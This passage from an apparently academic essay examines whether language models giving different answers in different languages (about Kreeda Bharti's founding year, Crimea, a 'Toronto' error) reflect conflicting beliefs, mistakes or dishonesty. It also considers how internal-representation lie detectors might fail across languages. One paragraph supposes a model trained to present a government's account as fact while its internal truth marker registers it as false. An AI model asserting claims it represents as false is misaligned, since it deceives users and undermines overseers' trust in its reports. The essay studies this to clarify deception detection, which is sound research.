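The founding year of Kreeda Bharti is a different case, because the model may have no belief about it to express in Hebrew. Gemini's Hebrew answers clustered around 1992, which fits a state between having the year in Hebrew and lacking it. If the answers had been spread over centuries, the model would be better described by Elga and Rayo's table, which would list the year as available in Hindi and missing in Hebrew. A wrong year that changes with every attempt is a guess, so it shouldn't count as a second, conflicting belief. Missing beliefs are probably common for obscure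 facts in another script, since *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found that such facts rarely transferred from English to Persian.

When asked about Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian. Two opposed beliefs could produce these answers, but so could one consistent belief that Russia controls the territory and most states recognize it as Ukraine's, because the question forced the model to pick one country. Assigning GPT-4 a role changed its choices, which supports the idea that it was reporting what a certain kind of speaker would say. The truth marker helps little here because researchers validate it on settled claims, and it could be tracking what speakers of the language accept. Researchers could instead ask separately who controls Crimea, who claims it and what most states recognize, and see whether any of those answers change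 with the language.

### Dishonest or mistaken

Pierre says contradictory things about London without lying, because he believes each one when he says it. So two different answers from a model do not show that it is dishonest. It would be dishonest only if it represented its answer as false while giving it, used this representation, and gave the answer because it was false or because it suited the audience.

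The answer "Toronto" doesn't meet this standard, even if LLaMA2 represented the right answer internally. Nothing suggests that the model chose Toronto to mislead Chinese speakers, and a fault in the last layers is closer to a slip of the tongue. Similarly, hidden knowledge isn't concealment. The model in the Volvo example probably failed to use what its representations contained. An invented year for Kreeda Bharti is a factual mistake, but if the model states it without any sign of doubt, it also misrepresents how reliable the answer is.

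Divergent answers about disputed facts come closest to dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a government's account in one language, and the model presents that account as fact even though its internal marker of truth registers it as false in that language. If changing the marker also changed how the model handled the question, it would be reasonable to call the model dishonest, although the developer would bear most of the responsibility. None of the studies of political answers across languages included this test, so their results show bias but don't establish that the models were lying.

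Whether divergent answers show one belief or several matters to developers who want to detect lies by reading a model's internal representations. If the model represents truth differently in Bengali, a detector trained only on English could mistake that difference for deception, flagging honest answers and missing false ones. Developers would need to test the detector in each language, on facts the model demonstrably knows in that language, before treating an alarm as evidence of dishonesty.
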